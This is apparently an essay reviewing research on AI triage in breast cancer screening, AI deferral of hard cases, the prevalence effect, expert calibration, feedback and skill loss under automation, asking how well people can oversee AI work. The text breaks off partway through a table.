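The GEMINI study separated these two uses of AI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women in one region of the UK who all had the usual double reading. People looked again at 1,345 exams where the AI had recommended a recall and the readers had not. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found. In four of the 11 cases, readers had already discussed the images and cleared them.

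The triage in GEMINI took place only in simulation. The AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman didn't need a recall. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation assumes people would read just as well with a different workload. The example of the 1,000 cases doesn't show whether they would.

MASAI provides the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned women to have their exams read with or without AI. The AI scored each exam from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. Lund University, which ran the trial, reports that using AI increased the number of cancers detected by 29% and reduced reading by 44%. An interim analysis summarized in *Augmentation or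 erosion?* found slightly more recalls with AI but the same false-positive rate, 1.5%, in both groups.

To check whether screening misses fewer cancers, researchers count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, as well as the cancers found at screening. They need both counts because some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused symptoms. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, as the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Still, the result is good evidence that replacing the second radiologist for most exams did not cause a large rise in missed cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with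 AI and 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

In Denmark, one radiologist instead of two read the exams that AI rated as low risk. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared 60,751 women screened before this change with 58,246 screened after it. Cancer detection increased, but the median time since a woman's previous screening had also grown, from 845 to 993 days. This gave cancers longer to develop, which could explain part of the increase. A later analysis of 270,974 women by Lauritzen found that the interval-cancer ratio had fallen from 30.3% to 26.7%.

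People can catch problems in cases that AI classifies as easy when they have information the AI lacks. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, Vejborg (2026), the head of the Danish program, reports that radiologists recalled 215 women from 53,438 low-risk exams and found 14 cancers. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's last exam. The radiologists could compare the images with earlier ones, but the AI had rated the exams as low risk without those earlier images, which would have made them look suspicious.

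The evidence that AI improves cancer detection is less certain than individual results suggest. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled three randomized or paired trials and found 13% more detected cancers with AI, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. Five non-randomized studies gave a larger and more precise estimate, a 22% gain. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that this pattern is expected if the non-randomized studies compared groups that differed in ways other than the use of AI.

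### Rare targets and the effect of feedback

Removing normal mammograms might also make radiologists better at finding the cancers that remain, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays they searched contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

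In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these added, only about 1% of the exams showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 exams in a laboratory session, where half the exams showed cancer, and missed only 12%. The session differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But the radiologists thought the exams in the clinic were from real patients, so any difference in motivation should have helped them there.

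Kunar gives two likely reasons for the effect. People stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Wanting stronger evidence makes people miss more targets even if their ability to detect them hasn't changed. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images contain a target, and someone who reports anything mildly suspicious finds 90 of them and raises 990 false alarms. Under the standard statistical model of detection, a stricter person with the same ability might find 70 and raise about 205 false alarms. The stricter person misses 30 targets instead of 10 but makes 235 total errors instead of 1,000. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight when serious problems are rare and missing one does much more harm than a false alarm.

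Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't consistently change. The average shift may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results.

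People became even stricter about reporting a target when they learned after every image whether they had been right. Since most images contain no target, they mostly learned that they had been right to report nothing. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this strengthens people's expectation that there is nothing to find. Summaries after a whole block of images had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on such summaries came from one publication.

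This complicates the premise that people judge less accurately where feedback is poor. Immediate feedback gives people a more accurate idea of how rare targets are, which can make them stricter about reporting one. That can reduce their total errors but lead them to miss more of the rare cases that matter most. Poor feedback could therefore lower overall accuracy without increasing dangerous misses. Laboratory experiments with constant feedback may also overstate the prevalence effect in workplaces, where people seldom find out immediately whether they were right.

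Removing normal exams from breast screening would probably help only a little, because cancer would still be rare in the remaining exams. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found cancer in 0.64% of all exams and in 1.6% of those not tagged as normal. Evans and colleagues considered a similar increase, from about 0.3% to 1%, too small to have much effect on how many cancers radiologists missed.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, provide a way to estimate how many more cancers radiologists would have to find in the remaining exams to offset those missed through automation. They used AI risk scores to simulate triage on 114,229 past mammograms. A cautious rule removed 36% of the exams from the radiologists' workload, including 30 with cancers that radiologists had found. The remaining exams included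 129 with cancers that radiologists had missed, so they would have to find 30 of those, or 23%, to break even. A more aggressive rule removed 75% of the exams, including 141 with cancers that radiologists had found. Only 66 exams with missed cancers remained, so even finding all of them couldn't have made up the loss.

Bernstein and colleagues illustrate their method by assuming that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they used to miss, but they stress that nobody knows the true figure. They also expect radiologists to recall more healthy women from the remaining exams, as would happen if radiologists became less strict about whom to recall. But the cautious rule would spare 2,444 women without cancer the recalls they received when radiologists read every exam.

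### Likely disease is different from difficulty

These studies are good evidence that triage can work in breast screening, but weaker evidence about people who get only the hard cases. The machine in the 1,000-case example removes cases that are easy to judge, whereas screening AI picks out exams unlikely to show cancer. An exam with a large, obvious tumor gets a high score and goes to radiologists, even though it is one of the easiest to judge. The average remaining exam may be harder than before, but triage by likelihood of disease doesn't guarantee it.

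Triage also changes how often people learn whether they were right, and it does so in opposite directions in the two examples. A recalled woman has further tests, which may include a biopsy, and these usually establish whether she has cancer. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 4.5% of all women but 9.2% of those without a normal tag. If they had read only the untagged exams, they would therefore have received a firm answer about twice as often. In the 1,000-case example, triage lowers the share of the reviewer's judgments with a known outcome from 74% to 10%. An engineer who gets only disputed software design questions is much more like the reviewer, because no test settles a design question the way a biopsy settles a diagnosis.

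In every program, at least one person still looked at each mammogram, including the easy ones. Only simulations removed exams from human reading altogether, and a simulation that relies on past readings can't show whether radiologists would search differently or lose skill over several years. The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy.

### Judging cases that a machine passes on

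Some systems sort by difficulty more directly, passing a case to a person when the machine is likely to be wrong. Computer scientists call this learning to defer or selective prediction. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested it in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The task was to decide whether a photograph contained an animal, which can be hard if the animal is distant or camouflaged. On the full collection, the AI was 97.2% accurate and individual volunteers were 96.1% accurate. The system deferred only about 1% of the photographs.

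Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people to judge 80 of the deferred photographs. For each photograph, they told people that the AI had deferred, showed them its prediction, did both, or did neither. With no information about the AI, people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling them only that the AI had deferred raised this to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people realized the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but didn't measure how long anyone spent.

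Showing people the AI's prediction made them less accurate on average. They tended to follow the prediction when they were unsure. On photographs that the AI had misjudged, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Overseers may therefore do better if they judge a deferred case before seeing the AI's answer.

People also struggled with the photographs that the machine misjudged. Without seeing its prediction, they were right about 66.3% of the photographs it had judged correctly but only 50.5% of those it had misjudged. Bondi and colleagues had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right about exactly half, so the overall accuracy doesn't apply to all deferred cases. But the pattern is discouraging for any plan that relies on people to catch a machine's mistakes. People are most useful where their errors fall on different cases from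 the machine's or where they have different information, as the Danish radiologists did with earlier mammograms.

Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other tasks or for experts. Two specialists who tried the same task also did better when they knew that the AI had deferred, though their other results differed. Deferral can leave people with cases they can't judge, but it can also help them. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, describes a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which delegation by an AI system improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about it.

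A newer experiment examined what happens when most of the deferred cases are of the same kind. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify 150 galaxy images that an AI system had deferred as smooth or not smooth, without feedback. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth images in the group where half the images were smooth, 62% in the group where 90% were, and 79% in the group where 10% were.

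People therefore did worse on whichever kind was common, whereas the prevalence effect would make them worse on the rare kind. Pesenti and colleagues compare this to a multiple-choice exam in which the answer is B so many times in a row that students start to doubt themselves and choose something else. In the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong than those who changed after a short run. This didn't happen in the balanced group. Pesenti and colleagues consider this analysis exploratory.

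Their result fits a pattern that Caruso and colleagues describe in other classification experiments. When one category becomes rare and people get no feedback, they sometimes begin to apply it too broadly. Changing how common problems are among the cases people see could therefore have different effects depending on whether they get feedback on their judgments. People overseeing an AI system that defers hard-to-check cases to them will often lack that feedback.

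People are also likely to get lopsided sets of cases in practice, because AI systems tend to be less sure about kinds of cases that were scarce in their training data. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where one class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rare class. On the galaxy images, the researchers made one class scarce in training, and about 90% of the images deferred by each of two of the methods then belonged to that class.

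Across both kinds of galaxy, average accuracy was 75% with the balanced set and about 65% with the lopsided ones. If the reviewer's accuracy on the 200 hard cases fell by the same amount, combined accuracy would drop to 92.2%, below the 93.4% the reviewer achieved without the machine. However, the participants were not astronomers, and nobody had told them what mix of images to expect. A specialist who knew that most deferred cases were of one kind would have less reason to doubt a long run of identical answers.

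## How expert accuracy and calibration depend on feedback

According to premise 3, people judge less accurately where feedback is poor, and they are also worse at knowing how accurate they are. Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust expert judgment, partly because they had studied different experts. Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often very good, while Daniel Kahneman's experiments mostly revealed errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set out to describe their disagreement and found that they agreed on most points, including when to trust an expert's intuition.

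### Two conditions for skilled judgment

To make accurate intuitive judgments, an expert needs a regular environment, where observable cues reliably go with later outcomes. The expert also needs a chance to learn those regularities through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Both conditions follow from the view that intuition is simply recognition, which Kahneman and Klein take from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. A cue reminds the expert of something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. This can't work if no cue predicts the outcome, or if the expert never found out which cues went with which outcomes.

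Fire commanders meet both conditions. Klein found that they usually thought of only one plan, though he had expected them to choose between two. They imagined carrying out the plan and changed it if they saw a problem. They could do this because a burning building probably shows signs that it is about to collapse, and because they had seen many fires. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could also detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses described signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

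Picking stocks fails the condition of regularity, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, its price would already have risen. Long-term political forecasting seems to fail it too. In a 15-year study of experts' forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists made no better long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. In bridge and poker, a good player loses many hands, but skill reliably improves the odds.

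In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed which professions show expertise. Kahneman and Klein report that his list of those that do included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The professions with expertise tended to have predictable outcomes and good feedback, and to involve judging things that don't change during the examination, such as soil samples.

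Shanteau listed professions whose experts perform well and professions whose experts perform poorly, and nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for people who are expert at some tasks in their job but not others, and they think it is the rule. An organization therefore can't decide whom to trust by profession alone.

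### An unpredictable world or a missing outcome

Stockbrokers and admissions officers both judge poorly, but probably for different reasons. A stockbroker soon learns how a share performed, but could hardly have predicted it from what was known beforehand. Success at college is easier to predict, but an admissions officer may not hear how admitted students did, and can't find out how the rejected ones would have done. Better feedback could help the admissions officer but would do little for the stockbroker.

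One way to tell these causes apart is to check whether another method can predict the outcome from the same information. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with those of a formula or other mechanical procedure. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Formulas had a large advantage in predicting college performance, among other outcomes, so college performance must be at least partly predictable.

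Some errors come from inconsistency. In another study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher then built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula gives the same answer every time for the same information. A clinician could therefore know which signs matter and still judge poorly.

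Such a comparison is hard to run for software designs or research agendas, because too few outcomes are on record to build or test a formula. If people judge these poorly, the reason could be that the consequences are predictable but engineers never learn them, or that the consequences depend mostly on later events nobody could foresee. If the second explanation is right, taking checkable work away from people would do less damage than the argument suggests, because they would judge the remaining work poorly either way.

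Feedback can also be misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, in which feedback accurately shows how judgments turned out, from wicked ones, in which people are likely to learn the wrong lessons. One of his examples is an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease he was predicting. A research director who gives favored projects more staff and computing power could be misled in a similar but milder way, since the extra resources would help those projects succeed whether or not they were the best ideas.

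Even accurate feedback sometimes has no effect. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained convinced, case by case, that he could tell how a candidate would do. Baseball scouts also had plenty of opportunity to learn but often ignored important variables and gave too much weight to a player's appearance.

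Laboratory experiments suggest that people can fail to learn from outcomes partly because they can't tell which part of their judgment was wrong. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022) reviews studies in which people predicted something, such as a student's exam grade, from several pieces of information. When there were more than two or three pieces, telling people the right answer usually taught them nothing, and in complex tasks it could make them worse. Someone who learns that a forecast was too high still doesn't know whether they gave too much weight to past grades or too little to absences. People learned faster when the pieces of information were suggestions from different advisers, because they could see from the outcome which adviser had been closer. Overseers might likewise find it faster to learn which of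 several AI systems to trust than to learn how to judge the work itself.

### How researchers measure calibration

To measure calibration, researchers ask people how confident they are in each judgment, group the judgments by stated confidence, and count how many in each group were correct. Here are invented results for a reviewer who made 300 judgments:

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Correct | Overconfidence |
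|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | None |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 10 points |
| 100% | 100 | 80 | 20 points |

The reviewer's average confidence is 80% and average accuracy is 70%, so the reviewer is overconfident by 10 points overall. The table shows that judgments made with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, but "certain" judgments are wrong one time in five.

A second reviewer who is also right 70% of the time, and who says "70%" about every judgment, would be perfectly calibrated. But this reviewer's confidence would be useless for deciding which judgments someone else should check. The reviewer has no resolution, which is the researchers' term for how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgments from their mistakes. The first reviewer is overconfident but has some resolution.

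The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, where a correct judgment counts as 1 and a mistake as 0, so lower scores are better. The first reviewer scores 0.22 and the second 0.21, while someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25.

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler reported in 1977 that when US forecasters gave a chance of rain, it rained about that often. Keren reported in 1987 that expert bridge players were also well calibrated about whether a contract would succeed, while amateurs were overconfident. Both groups of experts repeatedly make the same kind of prediction and soon learn the result.

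Clinical psychologists and psychotherapists get much less useful feedback from their work. Kahneman and Klein write that psychotherapists may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but that feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report early studies in which practicing clinical psychologists were no better at diagnosis than psychology students. They also report that, across many kinds of prediction, people who are 90% confident are typically right about 70% of the time.

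This contrast fits premise 3, but it can't show how much of the difference is due to feedback. Tomorrow's weather may be more predictable than a patient's next five years, and forecasters get constant practice at stating their confidence as a number. Even forecasters are less successful at predicting hail than temperature.

People can't make up for missing feedback by examining how sure they feel, because a correct intuition and a mistaken one feel alike. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends much more on how well the available information fits together than on how good it is. Flimsy, repetitive evidence therefore tends to make people too confident. This is a particular problem for anyone reviewing AI-written reports, which can be coherent and well organized even when the underlying work is poor.

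### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In the usual experiment, people choose between two answers to a general knowledge question and state their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

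Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, found a similar pattern with trivia questions that had no answer choices. Students got 21% of the hard questions right but were 28.5% confident on average, which made them overconfident by 7.5 points. On easy questions they got 79% right but were only 67.6% confident. Their confidence was 39 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones, too small an increase to match the 58-point rise in accuracy.

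The effect also appears outside trivia. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, briefly showed people a tiny square and asked which half had a gap. Between the easiest and hardest gap positions, accuracy fell from 78% to 63%, but confidence fell only from 77% to 73%.

This effect looks alarming for oversight because, if AI takes the easy cases, people would be most overconfident on the work they have left. However, two papers give strong reasons to doubt that the effect reveals a flaw in how people think.

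### The case against the effect

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, identify three statistical problems that can produce the hard-easy effect even when people's underlying confidence is sound.

If people make random errors when reporting how sure they are, they will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing should say 50%, so any error makes their reported confidence too high, while someone who is certain can only err downward.

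Another problem, which Juslin and colleagues call linear dependency, arises when researchers compare overconfidence with accuracy, because they calculate overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence. Suppose four groups of people are all 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run. On one short test, two groups are lucky and get 80%, while the other two get 70%. The lucky groups look underconfident by 5 points and the unlucky ones look overconfident by 5, even though the groups differ only in luck.

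The third problem is regression to the mean. Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly related, so when researchers pick out the questions with the lowest accuracy, confidence on them will usually be less extreme, and therefore too high. Juslin and colleagues accept that part of this effect may be real and repeatable, but doubt that it comes from biased thinking.

They also object to how researchers chose questions. People who write quizzes like surprising facts. A question about whether New York is farther north than Rome is interesting because New York's colder winters suggest the wrong answer. A fairer test would draw questions at random, for example by pairing cities from a complete list. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from questions that researchers had selected with 35 from questions drawn at random:

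| | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Average accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

Difficulty explains only part of the difference in overconfidence between selected and random questions. When Juslin and colleagues compared sets of hard questions that people answered with the same 65% accuracy, people were overconfident by 10 percentage points on the selected questions and by 5 on the random ones.

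Juslin and colleagues then corrected the results from their own laboratory, which all came from random questions. Before correction, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Correcting only for the ends of the scale reduced this to 4.1 points, and correcting only for linear dependency reduced it to 4.2, so each correction removed about a third of the effect. Making both corrections reduced it to 2.0 points, which could easily be due to chance. However, they warn that each correction relies on assumptions and that errors may accumulate when the two are combined.

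Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, goes further and proves mathematically that almost any realistic person will show the effect. Let *d* be the share of questions someone gets right on a test and *f* their average confidence, so that overconfidence is *f* − *d*. Across a series of tests, the effect appears whenever

SD(*f*) × corr(*d*, *f*) < SD(*d*)

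SD (standard deviation) measures how much something varies from test to test, and corr is the correlation between accuracy and confidence. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the condition always holds if confidence varies less than accuracy. It also holds for someone who picks confidence levels without reading the questions, because the correlation is then zero.

The effect holds even for someone whose confidence is exactly right on every question. Suppose this person has a 70% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly and always says "70%". If by chance they get nine right, they look underconfident by 20 points, and if they get five right, they look overconfident by 20 points. Merkle calculated that, in a typical case, the variance of the random errors in reported confidence would have to exceed about 0.167 for the effect to disappear. Estimates from real experiments are between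 0.015 and 0.03. The effect would otherwise disappear only on tests where people were nearly certain about every question.

Merkle concludes that the effect can't be used to distinguish good judges from bad ones or to support any particular theory of confidence. That seems right about the effect's presence, but its size can still be informative. If tests really differed in difficulty and each had thousands of questions, luck would average out, and a person whose confidence on every question matched their chance of being right would show almost no effect. Luck also can't explain much of Pulford and Colman's result, because they had sorted their questions by difficulty in a pilot study with other students, so the same lucky answers didn't affect both the sorting and the results. Errors at the ends of the scale could still have contributed.

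### Why the gap matters whatever its cause

An organization that relies on a reviewer's confidence needs to know how often the reviewer is right when they say "90%". If the figure is too high because the reviewer uses the scale imprecisely, the organization will still approve too many bad changes. Regression and errors at the ends of the scale will recur for as long as people report their confidence in the same way, but a gap between confidence and accuracy that comes from linear dependency is due to luck and won't recur in the next batch of cases.

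Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. The reviewer of 1,000 cases became overconfident once a machine took the easy ones, but that example assumed the reviewer's confidence stayed the same. A reviewer who is less confident about hard cases may still be overconfident about them. If the reviewer were 95% confident on easy cases and 85% on hard ones, average confidence would almost match accuracy on the full caseload but would be 10 points too high on the hard cases alone. Someone relying on the reviewer's confidence would expect 30 mistakes in the 200 hard cases, but there would be 50.

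The critics' own results are some of the best evidence for this worry. When researchers selected the questions, confidence stayed at 73% while accuracy fell from 72% to 64%. People apparently relied on clues that usually work and could not know that the researchers had picked questions on which those clues often fail. Automated checks can select errors in a similar way. Mistakes that remain in AI-written code after testing, or in work that developers trained an AI system to make convincing, are more likely to look right. An engineer's confidence might be right for ordinary code but too high for code that has been through such testing or training. Nobody in these experiments was reviewing AI output, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

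### Experiments on whether feedback helps

Professions differ in more than the feedback they provide, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Experiments isolate it by asking people the same questions and giving feedback to only some of them, and the results are mixed.

Pulford and Colman gave 150 students 20 questions each. Some heard the correct answer after every question, and the others heard the answers only at the end. Feedback had no significant effect on overconfidence. Calibration on the hard questions did improve later in the test, which Pulford and Colman attribute to students noticing for themselves how they were doing. They also argue that feedback should help little when easy and hard questions are mixed, because students can then learn little about the next question from the last answer. That is plausible, and real caseloads are usually mixed, but mixing can't explain their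 own result, since each student got questions of only one difficulty.

Niu and Harvey found that in earlier studies, feedback tended to make people's confidence more accurate when all the questions were of one kind, but had no effect when the questions were unrelated. In one experiment, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. Those who were told whether they were right lost their overconfidence by the fourth block of questions, while those who weren't told stayed overconfident. Other results fit this pattern less well. When people compared the sizes of European countries or capitals, feedback reduced their underconfidence on easy pairs but not their overconfidence on hard ones.

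Niu and Harvey's own experiments come close to the fair test of premise 3, because people with and without feedback judged the same material. Participants saw ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country, forecast the next year's figure, and stated how likely their forecast was to be within 20% of the true figure. They did this for ten countries, with only some participants learning the true figure after each forecast. All participants then did the same for ten more countries without feedback.

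In the first experiment, with 87 people in the analysis, feedback changed several things at once:

| Average over both sets of countries | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast too high by | 0.22 points | 0.38 points |
| Random scatter in forecasts | 0.78 points | 0.68 points |
| Total error | 0.88 points | 0.88 points |
| Confidence | 48% | 58% |
| Overconfidence | 24 points | 33 points |

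People with feedback were less inclined to overestimate inflation, but their forecasts became more erratic, so they were no more accurate overall. Niu and Harvey suggest that seeing the real figures made inflation look more volatile and that people tried to imitate this volatility in their forecasts. Averaging several people's forecasts would remove much of the scatter while preserving the reduction in overestimation. For a single forecaster, however, the experiment doesn't support premise 3's claim about accuracy.

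One experiment gives some support to the idea that calibration depends on feedback. Without feedback, people's overconfidence grew from 29 points in the first set of countries to 38 in the second, apparently because they thought practice had made them better. Among people who received feedback, it stayed at 24 points, even though nobody got feedback during the second set. A larger experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, also found that feedback reduced overconfidence, but only by about 5 points, and that learning the results ten times helped no more than learning them twice.

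Even with feedback, people's Brier score in the first experiment was about 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by saying "50%" every time. Feedback also did not change the hard-easy effect. In both groups, overconfidence rose by roughly one point for every point that accuracy fell, so people were about as confident on countries that were hard to forecast as on easy ones. Participants had learned that they were wrong more often than they thought, but not which forecasts to doubt. An overseer who learned only this much would lower their confidence enough for the average case but too little for the hardest ones.

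Baranski and Petrusic found the reverse. They asked people to compare the distances of two lines from a central marker and told some of them after every trial whether they had been right. On difficult comparisons, feedback improved resolution but did not affect calibration. The two tasks differ so much that it is hard to say which result would apply to reviewing code or research.

People can also become better calibrated without feedback. Pulford and Colman describe an experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each possible answer. Their accuracy didn't change, but they became much less overconfident. The researchers still had to check the answers to know that this method worked.

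All these experiments were short, and most participants were students or members of the public. Larrick and Feiler report that top-level expertise typically takes about 10,000 hours of practice, although some chess players have become grandmasters in about 3,000. A null result after 20 trivia questions is therefore very weak evidence of what an engineer learns from ten years of seeing programs fail. The long-term evidence comes mainly from comparing professions. Those comparisons provide the strongest evidence, but their results are also the hardest to attribute to feedback alone.

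### Does skill carry over to work without feedback?

The argument that people lose something when AI takes over checkable work depends on the assumption that doing this work helps them judge work that is harder to check. That assumption may not hold, because Larrick and Feiler report that superior performance in one field transfers very little to others. After a glance, chess masters remember a position from a real game far better than beginners do. They lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, because they have learned the patterns of chess rather than improved their memory in general.

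Expert skill can depend on how information is presented. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, a written list of all the visible signs, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even though it was accurate, probably because they had their own way of looking for the signs that mattered. An experienced engineer who starts reading an AI system's summaries of code instead of the code itself might lose some skill for the same reason.

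Code review and design review are much closer to each other than chess is to medicine, so more skill may carry over. But even within a profession, people can be expert at one task and not at a closely related one. Financial analysts, in Kahneman and Klein's example, may be good at judging whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced, which requires knowing what other investors have already taken into account.

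Confidence may carry across these boundaries more easily than skill does. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts know a great deal about a company or a conflict and get good feedback on their short-term judgments. Kahneman suspects that success with those judgments makes them feel qualified to make long-term ones, at which they have little or no skill. If engineers are similar, years of catching bugs could make them overconfident about architecture, and losing that work to AI might make them more cautious.

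Klein's experts, by contrast, often know the limits of their expertise. Engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists usually refuse to give opinions outside their area, and skilled physicians can recognize when a case fits no familiar pattern. Kahneman and Klein think clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes help such people learn those limits. On this view, checkable work teaches people when to distrust their own judgment, which would be especially valuable to someone overseeing work that nobody can check.

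A few experiments have tested whether improvements in calibration carry over. In a 1980 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff that Pulford and Colman describe, 12 acquaintances of the researchers answered general knowledge questions in sessions of 200 and received detailed statistics on their calibration. Most of the improvement came after the first session, and the improvement extended to some other tasks but not all. An earlier study by Adams and Adams also found that training helped on some related tasks. Niu and Harvey's participants kept their improvement when they moved on to new countries without feedback, but they were doing the same task minutes later.

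None of these experiments tested whether feedback on checkable cases improves judgment on harder cases from the same job, which is the carry-over that matters most for oversight. To test this, researchers would need to train one group on checkable cases with feedback, give another group no such training, and compare their judgments on the harder cases. Those cases could be old software designs or research proposals whose results the researchers know but the participants don't. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much of an engineer's judgment about design comes from years of fixing bugs, or whether those years mainly make the engineer more confident.

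## How skill and vigilance change when machines do routine checking

According to premise 4, people lose practice and track records when machines take over the checkable work. The psychologist Bainbridge made the classic argument about lost practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from industrial plants and aircraft.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge points out that engineers who try to automate away human operators they see as unreliable can only automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

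Taking over from an automated system requires skills that watching it doesn't maintain. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level by hand with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. An expert who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. If the readings start to swing, that person can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own corrections. Operators also take over mainly when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than the everyday job used to require.

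Knowledge fades as well, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching can't replace that. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. Even a skilled person needs time to understand what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in an emergency can't do that.

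After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for operators to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do, since they have little basis for rejecting any of its decisions.

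That last point is too strong for work that is easy to check. An operator who can't reproduce a computer's calculations can still see that a tank is overflowing. The half-hour limit applies to continuous watching, but a code reviewer reads one change at a time and can take breaks. Bainbridge's points about practice apply more directly to reviewing AI's work.

### Four ways oversight can weaken

Bainbridge's argument combines several mechanisms that have different remedies. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would happen if someone switched the machine off and the same people did the work alone:

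| Mechanism | Whom it affects | How soon it starts | With the machine off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill fades with disuse | Experienced people | Probably months or years | They do worse until they have practiced again |
| Skill never develops | Beginners | At the start of a career | They do badly until someone trains them |
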